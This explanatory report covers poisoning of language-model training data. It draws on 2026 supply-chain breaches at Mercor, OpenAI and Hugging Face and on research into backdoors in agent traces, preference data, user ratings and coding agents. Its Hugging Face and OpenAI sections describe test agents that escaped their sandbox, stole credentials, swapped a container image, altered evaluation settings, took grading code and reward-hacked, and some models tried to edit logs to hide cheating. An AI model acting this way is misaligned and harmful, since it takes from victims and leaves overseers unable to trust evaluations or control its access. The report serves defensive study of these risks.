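Most intruders would probably rather steal data or models than poison training data. A thief who copies a model's parameters has a working product immediately, and stolen customer records can bring in money within weeks. An intruder who poisons training data gets nothing until the developer has trained and released a model, which can take months. The result is also uncertain, since Hu and colleagues saw success rates vary widely between training runs that differed only in random seeds.

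This is a good reason to expect little poisoning from criminals, but it applies less to states. Stealing a model lets a state use it, while poisoning the model lets the state influence everyone else who uses it. One break-in could serve both purposes. Theft also requires moving a very large file out of the company, whereas poisoning can take only a small change inside it. Monitoring for large outgoing transfers would miss that change, and Banerjee warns that even perfect protection against theft would leave the training data exposed.

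An intruder who wants to change a model's behaviour could instead tamper with the finished model rather than its training data. Crude damage is easy to detect, because setting parameters to zero leaves an obvious pattern and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse than its last saved copy. Banerjee suspects that some developers are moving too fast to check even for these signs.

Replacing the whole model is a more serious alternative. The attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere, tests it until the backdoor works, and swaps it for the real one. This is faster and more certain than poisoning the developer's data, but a routine check would show that the replacement's hash doesn't match that of the model the developer approved. With poisoned data, the developer trains the compromised model itself and records its hash as genuine, so the same check wouldn't detect the attack.

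Hackers could also target the computers that run a model. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) reports that the security firm Eclypsium warns that tampering with these computers' software or firmware could bias a model towards insecure code. The attacker wouldn't have to wait for a training run. But the change would affect only the compromised machines and last only until someone repaired them, while a backdoor in the parameters is present wherever the developer installs the model.

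Some attackers may not need a break-in. Hu and colleagues point out that their attack requires only that poisoned documents enter a web crawl. An outsider might manage that for a simple backdoor, but would find it much harder to place hundreds of thousands of documents or to reach private post-training data. Altering data from inside makes the most sense in those two cases, and it suits an attacker who can wait months for a result that may not come.

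## What did the 2026 break-ins at AI developers and suppliers reach?

Intruders in 2026 reached files at the data supplier Mercor, source code at OpenAI, and the servers that process datasets at Hugging Face. In two cases they could also make changes. At Hugging Face they had permission to edit private code, and inside OpenAI's research systems they replaced a trusted piece of software with their own version. No company has reported altered training data, but how much that rules out depends on how thoroughly each one checked. Mercor, whose work goes straight into post-training, did not address whether training data was altered in its notice to the people affected.

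### From a security scanner to Mercor's files

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The attackers reached Mercor through two free software tools that other companies had built into their systems.

The break-ins began with Trivy, which programmers use to scan software for security flaws. TechInformed dates that compromise to 19 March. The open-source project LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its automated build process, so the compromised scanner ran close to LiteLLM's keys. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* identifies the attackers as a group called TeamPCP and reports that they obtained the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which people install Python software. In its *Security Update* (2026),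 LiteLLM says only that it believes the compromise came from Trivy.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The tool connects applications to AI services, so a computer that runs it is likely to hold valuable keys. The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to the attackers. The attackers had uploaded the finished packages directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean and reading it before installation would not have revealed the attack.

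Mercor was one of the companies that used LiteLLM. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, confirms that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems and that the intruder downloaded data. The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", but that description fits Trivy.

### When did it happen?

According to Mercor's notice, the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March. Some accounts mistakenly place the attack in April, probably because the story became public around the end of that period. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents is dated 31 March, and Fortune's article appeared on 2 April.

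The sources also disagree about how long people could install the malicious packages. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, gives the same figure. That would mean PyPI blocked the packages at about 11:20. But Integrity360, a security company, says the packages were discovered at 11:48 and blocked at 13:38. FutureSearch, which first reported them to PyPI, was still adding the second bad version to its public warning at 12:30.

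PyPI is unlikely to have blocked the packages before anyone reported them, so three hours is more plausible than 40 minutes. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the software before 16:00 that day to check their systems, which allows for the longer period.

The malware was discovered largely by luck. According to Integrity360, an error in the malware made it copy itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch. Better-written malware could have stayed available for much longer.

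### Did training methods leak?

Mercor has confirmed that the intruder took personal information about its experts but hasn't said how much data it lost. Two figures come from people trying to sell the data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed hundreds of gigabytes, The Record reported, while BeyondMachines describes 4 terabytes listed for auction.

The amount of data taken would be a poor measure of the poisoning risk anyway. A short document explaining how a client wants answers graded could help an attacker decide what to plant far more than a terabyte of personal files would.

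Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. The summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) goes further, stating that the breach exposed AI training information and led Meta to halt its work with Mercor. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. Meta's pause shows it took the breach seriously, but a customer might well stop working with a compromised supplier before knowing what the intruder had taken.

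The security company Halborn says that the stolen data included Anthropic's naming conventions for its tools, and that unauthorised people used these to work out how to reach Anthropic's Mythos model. If so, the breach exposed confidential information about a client, but tool names don't reveal which data a developer uses or how it filters that data. Mercor had finished its investigation by the time of its notice, but the notice covers personal information and doesn't settle whether any client's methods leaked.

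Mercor also hasn't said whether the intruder could change files. Cloud keys often allow both reading and writing, so an intruder who downloaded data may also have been able to change it. With write access, an intruder could easily insert the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues used for their fine-tuning backdoor in six days.

Mercor's clients can use the dates to decide what to check. If a client received a batch before 24 March and kept its own copy, this intruder can't have altered that copy. Batches delivered during or after the break-in deserve more scrutiny, as do older batches that a client downloads again. The client could ask the experts who wrote the answers to confirm a sample, because the experts' memories or private drafts wouldn't depend on Mercor's systems.

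### The TanStack attack in May

Seven weeks after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP attacked TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications. The group released 84 malicious files across 42 packages on 11 May, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the attackers took control of TanStack's release system while it was building the software, rather than stealing a password for publishing the packages. The malicious packages therefore came from the official source, and a record of where they were built would have looked genuine.

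The malware infected two employees' computers at OpenAI. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the attackers got into a limited group of internal code repositories that those employees could use. They took a small number of credentials but, by OpenAI's account, no other information or code.

The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. An attacker with a stolen certificate could try to pass off a malicious program as an OpenAI product. OpenAI replaced the certificates, and it found no tampering when it reviewed the software approved under the old ones and checked its published apps.

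Those checks were thorough for apps, but they don't cover training data. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention datasets or filters, or whether the employees' accounts could edit the repositories or only read them. OpenAI found that no other code left the company, which is reassuring about confidentiality. It also found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no further access by the attackers, which is the closest the statement comes to ruling out later changes.

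OpenAI had already begun to introduce protections against this kind of attack, including a minimum age before anyone could install a new package, but the two computers didn't have the new settings yet. The age requirement would probably have stopped this attack, since the malicious packages were new.

### Hugging Face in July

AI agents, not a human attacker, carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The agents running the test escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for material that would help them pass.

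METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing its answers.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing software to run their commands, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The attack took effect as soon as the platform processed the dataset, whereas poisoning a model works only if a developer trains on the planted data.

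OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of what the agents reached. The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained complete control of at least one production machine and obtained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of computers. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. One agent read ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models.

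The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the tests the agents were taking. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this count covers only customer content. The agents also read an internal database and a stored secret containing 136 keys, although Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to reach stored credentials.

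### Could the agents have altered datasets?

The agents could probably have altered some datasets. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write permission on Hugging Face and shared the credentials with other agents. Anyone with those credentials might have been able to edit any datasets the 14 users maintained, without breaking into Hugging Face.

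The agents wrote to dataset repositories on the site, using them to pass on commands and store stolen files. OpenAI says that in one case an agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository to hold private data. OpenAI doesn't identify the owner. An agent that could add stolen files to a repository might also have been able to add training examples, although storing the files there isn't itself poisoning.

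Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. In a later timeline, it added that the agents read the internal database but never wrote to it, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze. Hugging Face hasn't said how it checked the datasets, for instance whether it compared them with earlier copies.

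Accounts differ on whether the agents changed the code repositories. According to noze's summary of the 27 July timeline, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access but found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches (separate working copies of the code) or workflow changes. But according to OpenAI's August report, agents modified a private repository on 13 July, opened a draft proposal to merge the change and triggered automated checks, which ran code for them. The proposal closed without being merged, and the branch was gone afterwards.

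The two versions agree if Hugging Face meant that no change remained or reached its released software. Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, another summary of the timeline, puts it that way, saying that the write access produced no change that shipped. That is good news for people who install Hugging Face's software, but it doesn't rule out changes that never shipped.

### Inside OpenAI's research systems

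Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. On 26 June some of them gained administrator rights over an internal store of software packages that served the environment used for both training and evaluation. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on duty concluded that they didn't need to stop the test. The agents held administrator access for about nine days, until OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after their heavy use crashed it.

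From 9 July an agent attacked the rebuilt store. It replaced a trusted container image, a ready-made bundle of software, with its own version under the same name. The agent was trying to get its test target to run the replacement, which would have let it complete the task. OpenAI confirmed that the swap had worked but found no evidence that any job had loaded the altered image.

This was a supply-chain attack within a single company. The image belonged to a cybersecurity benchmark, so a training job was unlikely to use it. If an intruder did the same to an image used for filtering data, their code would run with access to that data.

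On 19 July, some of the agents gained complete control of a machine, and others used a signing key left over from earlier activity to create new administrator credentials. One attack yielded 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also took over connections in a test environment that other agents were using. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI describes five agents that ran commands on its research computers that day, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

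Altering an evaluation can hide a problem in a model without changing the model itself. Developers rely on test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a poisoned model could pass if its scores were altered. Training on graded tasks also relies on grading code.

OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products. It doesn't report that the agents read or changed any training datasets on its systems, and doesn't say whether the credentials they took would have let them do so.

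The investigation found that corrupted training signals had reached a model, although no attacker had planted them. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it wasn't supposed to see. It gained access to the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the result, so training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI later found that this kind of behaviour became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

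Nobody set out to change the model, so this does not count as data poisoning, but it shows how an intruder could change a model deliberately. Someone who controlled the files in a training task could make unwanted behaviour earn a reward without editing any example answers. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, along with models derived from it.

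### Anthropic's business systems in October

The security start-up Cathedral said in October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents hadn't reached model weights (a model's parameters), source code or conversations.

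The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for outside researchers. Neither reported access to training data. Internal messages could still help someone planning to poison a model, for example if engineers had discussed which suppliers they used or why a filter kept failing.

### Why "no evidence of modification" depends on what was logged

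A company that finds no evidence of tampering may have checked every file or may have kept almost no records. The finding is only as strong as the chance that its investigators would have noticed a change. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise:

P(altered, given that nothing was found) = P(altered) × (1 − d) / [P(altered) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(altered)]

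Here P(altered) is the probability of tampering as estimated before the investigation, and *d* is the chance the investigators would detect tampering if it had happened. The formula holds only if they never mistake an innocent change for tampering.

Suppose the probability of a change was 5% before the investigation. If the investigators would catch a change 99% of the time, finding nothing reduces that probability to about 0.05%. If they would catch only a quarter of changes, finding nothing reduces it only to 3.8%. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the companies has published enough to estimate its own *d*.

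In its investigation, Hugging Face's team reconstructed about 17,600 actions, relying heavily on logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. The team retrieved some of these logs while it was stopping the attack. If the agents had wiped that computer first, the team would have had mainly Hugging Face's own logs. The true total may be higher than 17,600, since the team could count only the actions it recovered.

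The agents had disguised their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets they had stolen, according to noze. The team found the rest after working out how to decode them. Several security tools had also given warnings during the attack, but the system didn't combine them or give them high enough priority.

An intruder may also try to alter the logs. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change records of their own cheating to hide it from automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. Protecting logs depends on keeping them where an intruder can't edit them, and the theft of credentials for a monitoring tool shows that intruders may try to gain access.

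Hugging Face used records of network traffic to rule out bulk copying of its database, but such records would not show an edit to 90 example answers. To rule out small edits, a company needs a complete record of changes to the files or a trusted earlier copy.

Comparing files with a trusted copy is the most reliable way to tell whether an intruder changed them, because it doesn't require a record of what the intruder did. LiteLLM checked earlier releases by computing a hash of each one and comparing its contents with the matching source code. Hugging Face found that its published packages and container images matched the expected hashes. Its July disclosure therefore described its software as "verified clean", but reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public datasets.

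Customers of a breached supplier are in a harder position because they can't inspect its logs. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma raises this problem for companies that use AI products. It applies equally to developers that buy training data, who have to rely on the supplier's records for any changes made before delivery.

The table lists the cases. The five customer datasets at Hugging Face appear to have been test material, but the agents' access would have mattered in the same way if they had been training data.

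| Case | What the intruders reached | Could they read training data? | Could they change it? | Did anyone find tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 24–30 March | Some internal systems, including experts' personal information | Probably, but reports about clients' datasets are unconfirmed | Unknown | Mercor's notice neither reports it nor rules it out |
| OpenAI through TanStack, May | Two employees' computers, some code repositories and a few credentials | Not reported | Not stated | None in published apps; OpenAI's statement doesn't cover training data |
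| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Dataset servers, an internal database, private code and five customer datasets | Yes, some private datasets | Probably, at least through 14 users' accounts | Agents changed private code, but the change never shipped; no evidence of altered public datasets |
| OpenAI's research systems, June–July | A software store, a computing cluster, 956 secrets and grading code | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, in a software image and evaluation settings; none reported in training data |
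| Anthropic's business systems, October | Salary records, internal messages and some customer details | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |

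## How can bought, shared or machine-made data carry poison?

Post-training data comes from suppliers, public repositories, users and other AI models, any of which can pass on poison. A small amount can be enough. In one experiment, adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones made a customer-service agent send customers' details to an attacker in 97% of tests.

Developers discard most web pages before pretraining, but a developer that has paid for a batch of answers intends to use it and may discard only what looks faulty. The batch is also small, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of it. A hundred poisoned pages among the 9.7 billion left in Olmo 3's data after duplicates were removed would be one in 97 million, while a hundred among 4,000 bought examples would be one in 40.

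Timing and format probably help explain why each poisoned example counts for more in post-training. Post-training comes last, so less clean training follows that could weaken the planted behaviour. When Hu and colleagues planted fake dialogues in pretraining data, little of the effect survived the later chat training, but a poisoned dialogue in post-training is part of that chat training. Post-training examples also look like the conversations and tasks the finished model will handle. Dataset size may not be the main reason, because when Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, they needed about as many poisoned examples in small datasets as in large ones.

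Training data can carry poison even when every answer in it is correct. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that a model trained on data including 100 poisoned examples, all correctly labeled, misclassified up to 55.6% of test texts containing the trigger.

### Three routes into an agent

Developers train AI agents on traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did in a task. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often have a strong "teacher" model perform the tasks and train a smaller "student" model on its traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to poison this process.

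They used two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline by calling software tools. In WebArena, an agent completes tasks in a web browser. The attacker wanted the agent to send the customer's data or the user's goal to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

The simplest method is to supply poisoned examples. For the shop agent, the researchers collected traces of a 72B model completing tasks successfully. They then added traces in which a tool's reply contained the trigger and the agent's next step sent the customer's data away. The agent then finished the customer's request, so the result looked normal.

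The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces and worked only 1% of the time with 80, but with 100 it worked 97% of the time. Attacking the web agent took more poisoned data. About 225 poisoned steps were the fewest that had any effect, and 454, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 99.1%.

The wording of the trigger mattered too. At a poison rate of 5%, a trigger made of natural-sounding text worked 98.2% of the time in the web tests, while a string of random characters of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues also found that an ordinary trigger worked far better than a rare one, although they planted their triggers in pretraining.

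The second route, environment poisoning, requires no access to the dataset. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output that a teacher model may read while recording traces. If the teacher obeys, the trace records the harmful action as a normal step, and the student model learns to copy it. Because this training changes the student's parameters, the prompt injection has an effect beyond the teacher's session.

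Boisvert and colleagues simulated this in the shop with a logging tool presented as being for legal compliance, which produced 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000. On the web, hidden page elements produced 1,242 poisoned samples out of 54,000. The web traces also had to pass checks by two models, one that inferred each trace's goal and another that judged whether the steps made sense.

Before training, the student models followed the same injected instructions 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web. After training, they followed them 100% and 91.65% of the time. Some of the increase on the web may have come from learning to operate a browser, since the web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks before training and 16.3% after. The researchers compared the poisoned students with untrained ones, but a student trained on clean traces would have been a fairer comparison. The poisoning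 makes a prompt injection work nearly every time, but the attacker would still have to show the injected text to the finished agent, because that text is the trigger.

The third route starts with a poisoned base model, which an unsuspecting developer downloads and fine-tunes on clean data. The researchers trained models with poison rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. Thousands of clean examples barely weakened the backdoor, even for WebArena, where they came from the same collection the attacker had poisoned.

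| Route | τ-Bench: poison | τ-Bench: success | WebArena: poison | WebArena: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 100 traces (2.5%) | 97.1% | 454 steps (1%) | 99.1% |
| Poisoned environment | 200 traces (5%) | 100% | 1,242 samples (2.3%) | 91.65% |
| Poisoned base model, after clean fine-tuning | 50% in the original model | Above 90% | 25% in the original model | 100% |

Clean fine-tuning weakened a similar backdoor much more in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment, probably because their models had learned it less strongly. In τ-Bench, the clean data may also have been too different to have much effect, since at most 70 of its examples were airline traces and the rest were general tool-use examples.

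Benchmark problems can carry poison too. Some coding agents improve themselves by building new tools after working through a benchmark. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), researchers planted tasks that led such an agent to write insecure code, then checked whether it copied the flaw into its tools. With either of two open models, the agent copied a disabled security-certificate check and a backdoor. In another case, the model proposed a safe version of the tool. The researchers had modified the prompt that suggests improvements, so an unmodified agent might behave differently. The attack changes the agent's tools, not its parameters, but traces the agent later produced for training could contain the same flaws.

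### Why screening missed the poisoned traces

Boisvert and colleagues ran the data through four guardrail models (classifiers that flag harmful content). None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned samples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 7.8% of the poisoned data but 51.8% of the clean shop data, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that are normal in customer service.

Traces from a poisoned environment should be easier to spot because they still contain the attacker's instructions. The guardrail AprielGuard found 69.3% of the poisoned web samples with no false alarms, but on the shop data the best of the four guardrails found only 20.8%.

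That would leave about 158 poisoned traces in the shop data and 380 poisoned samples in the web data, which Boisvert and colleagues consider enough for an attack. This seems likely for the shop data, because 100 were enough when the attacker supplied the examples directly. The web result is harder to predict, because 225 poisoned samples barely worked and 454 nearly always did. Those figures also came from a different student model and trigger.

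Checking the finished agent's actions gave mixed results. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the web with no false alarms. In the shop it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions it judged. Sending data to another service is often a legitimate part of an agent's job, so actions have to be judged against what the customer asked for. Another tool looked for unusual internal activity in the models with a poisoned base. It detected every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench and all of them in WebArena. These judging models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

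Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the poisoning either, because agents trained on directly poisoned traces completed about as many tasks as those trained on clean ones.

### Poisoned preferences

Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use it to score the main model's answers during further training. An attacker who changes enough of these comparisons can make the reward model give high scores to harmful answers.

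*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) measured how poisoned data affected a reward model's accuracy on comparisons that contained a trigger. Without poison, a 7B model ranked 73.3% of them correctly. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, which would be 200 comparisons in a set of 40,000, cut this to 42.5%, worse than chance. Poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 74%, so a developer checking only those would not have noticed the poisoning.

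An attack on a reward model may not affect the chatbot, because the chatbot still has to learn from the reward model's scores. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) followed an attack through both stages. The attacker wanted the chatbot to express a chosen opinion of a particular entity, such as a company. Attacks with a stronger effect on the reward model generally had a stronger effect on the chatbot, and this correlation increased over repeated rounds of training. Below a certain strength, every attack failed. Negative opinions were generally harder to plant than positive ones.

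*Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which the attacker poisoned 5% of the preference data. It also describes an attack that changed only the labels and trained a model to give longer replies when the input contained a trigger. Because the text of the answers was unchanged, someone checking it for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

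The developer's choice of training method affects how well a poisoning attack works. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested several preference-learning algorithms against an attack meant to make a model less well aligned, and the one called IPO was the most resistant. However, a developer who picks an algorithm for its resistance may give up some quality in the finished model.

### Ratings from ordinary users

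Some developers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot's answers. Unlike a supplier, a user who wants to poison this data can only rate answers that the chatbot has written.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe how a user could poison a chatbot through its feedback ratings. The user asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs up whenever it picks the false one. If the developer trains on those ratings, the model may start giving the false statement when answering ordinary questions.

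The random choice is there for a mathematical reason. The training methods in this study compare the model with its earlier version:

r(x, y) = log [ P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each P is the probability that a version of the model gives that answer. Training raises r for answers that users liked and lowers it for those they disliked. r would have almost no room to rise if the old model gave the false answer nearly every time, and the attacker would have nothing to reward if the model almost never gave it. A prompt that produces the false answer about half the time avoids both problems.

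To test how much preference training could change what a model presents as fact, Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker direct access to the data. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned with false claims, such as the existence of an invented animal. The model then selected the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of its answers to open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

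Those figures are an upper limit for a user who can only rate answers. Hillel and colleagues report that this weaker, ratings-only attack also worked, and that a few hundred interactions could plant invented facts, fake financial news or insecure coding habits.

The researchers simulated the ratings and didn't test a live service. A popular chatbot collects far more ratings than 2,000, so a few hundred from one attacker would be a much smaller share than 10%. They would still be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, but nobody has shown this for ratings. A developer could also search its logs for people who repeatedly ask for a random choice and always reward the same answer.

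### Supplying data or publishing a model

In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code on a user's computer. The two attacks give the attacker very different amounts of control.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures what it takes to plant a backdoor in a coding agent. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the altered version. The backdoored agent's harmful actions included deleting the user's files, leaking the commands they typed and opening their computer to remote control.

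The team started with about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks. To make a poisoned example, they inserted a trigger into something the agent read during a task and added a harmful command to its next step. Each one had a clean twin without the trigger or the command, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger and not to its surroundings. The poison rate *r* in this study is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of ordinary clean ones. With the twins included, the poisoned share of the whole training set is:

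share = r / (1 + 2r)

A poison rate of 50% therefore means that a quarter of the training set is poisoned, and a rate of 10% means about 8%.

When up to 10% of the training examples were poisoned (roughly 240 examples), the main attack never worked in code repositories the model hadn't seen before. At 25%, it worked between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the model and the harmful action, and at 50% it worked between 84% and 95% of the time. On tasks like those in the training set, it worked at least 86% of the time at both 25% and 50% poisoning.

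This gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks affects how to read the results from Boisvert and colleagues. Their 100-trace attack was trained and tested in the same simulated shop, and their web agent used the same websites throughout. An attack might need many more traces to make an agent react to a trigger in a new setting. When they tested a shop backdoor on airline tasks, it worked over 90% of the time, but that model had a poison rate of 50%. A supplier who provides only a small part of a developer's data could struggle to reach that rate. Syros and colleagues increased the share and the number of poisoned examples together, so it is less clear which made the difference.

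The effective examples also contained written reasoning in which the agent noted the trigger and said it would act on it. Without these passages, the attack's success rate in new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for a 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for a 9B model. A developer that reads the reasoning in bought traces could find them, but someone who downloads a finished model never sees its training data. Syros and colleagues note that other researchers have trained models to misbehave while their reasoning looks harmless, so this check may stop working.

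A publisher can also repair the damage that poisoning does to a model's performance. The fine-tuning cut the 4B model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, from 42.9% to 38.1%. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks brought it back up to 40.9%, while the backdoor's success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. Syros and colleagues say this extra training recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the 9B model that is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. With those runs included, its score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there after the extra training. A lower score would also be a poor warning sign, since fine-tuning small coding models on clean data can make them worse too.

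In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, of the security company AISLE, shows how cheap this kind of attack can be. Mada fine-tuned five open models on 2,500 examples each, 32% of them poisoned. The models learned to fix bugs correctly in all code, but to add an extra line when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In 941 tests, they added the line every time in kernel code and never elsewhere. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours, with about $30 in computing costs. The line was harmless and always the same, so the test doesn't show that a model could hide a different, subtle flaw in each program.

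Mada and the Kerkoporta team chose all the training data, the training method and when to stop, and they could test the backdoor before releasing anything. A supplier controls only its own contribution. The developer may filter that data, mix it with other data and train the model further afterwards. A model publisher may not need poisoned data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour. Advanced AI agents were able to detect these edits.

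After release, a publisher can't control which program a victim uses to run the model. The Kerkoporta backdoor worked 97% of the time for the 4B model in Claude Code, the program that had produced its training examples, but only 37% of the time in Codex, which issues commands in a different form. For the 9B model, the rates were 91% and 63%.

### Hidden traits in another model's output

A published model can also serve as a teacher, producing training data for other models. Any harmful steps in its traces can then reach the student, as in the environment attack. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait even from output unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

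Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest, in which a human reader would have no way to find the preference. They then asked the student about its favourite animal. In the best case with the standard setup, the student of a teacher told that it loved wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

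Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. The signal seems to lie in small patterns that depend on the teacher's parameters, and imitating those patterns moves a student in the same direction as the teacher only if both started from the same parameters. A developer that trains on a competitor's outputs is therefore at little risk from this effect. But any student can learn false claims or harmful actions that are written out in the data, whatever its base model.

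The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on the output of an earlier one with the same base. An outsider would normally need to break in to tamper with the earlier model if it is private. But anyone can download a popular open model, give a copy an unwanted trait and publish a dataset of the copy's innocent-looking answers. If other people fine-tune the same open model on that dataset, their versions might pick up the trait.

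Nief and colleagues argue that even this works only under narrow conditions. Their student models were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Tested without a system prompt, the student from the wolf experiment mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time.

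Their paper's title calls the effect an artifact of LoRA, and their results support that for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI doesn't publish, so LoRA may not explain every case. On current evidence, small developers are the most exposed, because many use LoRA and keep a model's default system prompt.

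## Has planted data changed a released model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which someone planted data to change a model, a developer trained on that data, and the released model behaved differently as a result. Researchers have carried out all three steps in experiments, but each of the best-known claims about real models lacks at least one of them. The best-documented influence comes from Chinese state media, which has entered training data in large amounts and probably makes chatbots more favourable to China's government. However, the state seems to have published this material to influence people, and any effect on AI models was a side effect.

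| Case | Did someone plant it to change models? | Did it enter training? | Did training on it change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and a jailbreak author | Unclear | Inferred, not checked | Not properly tested |
| Grok 4 and the same author | Apparently not | Reported | Plausible, but no controlled test reported |
| Pravda network | Probably, at least in part | Not shown | No good evidence |
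| Chinese state media | Apparently not | Yes, in a public dataset, and very probably in commercial ones | Yes in a small open model, and probably in commercial ones |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown, though a public crawl saved 14 documents | No evidence |

### A jailbreak author's name

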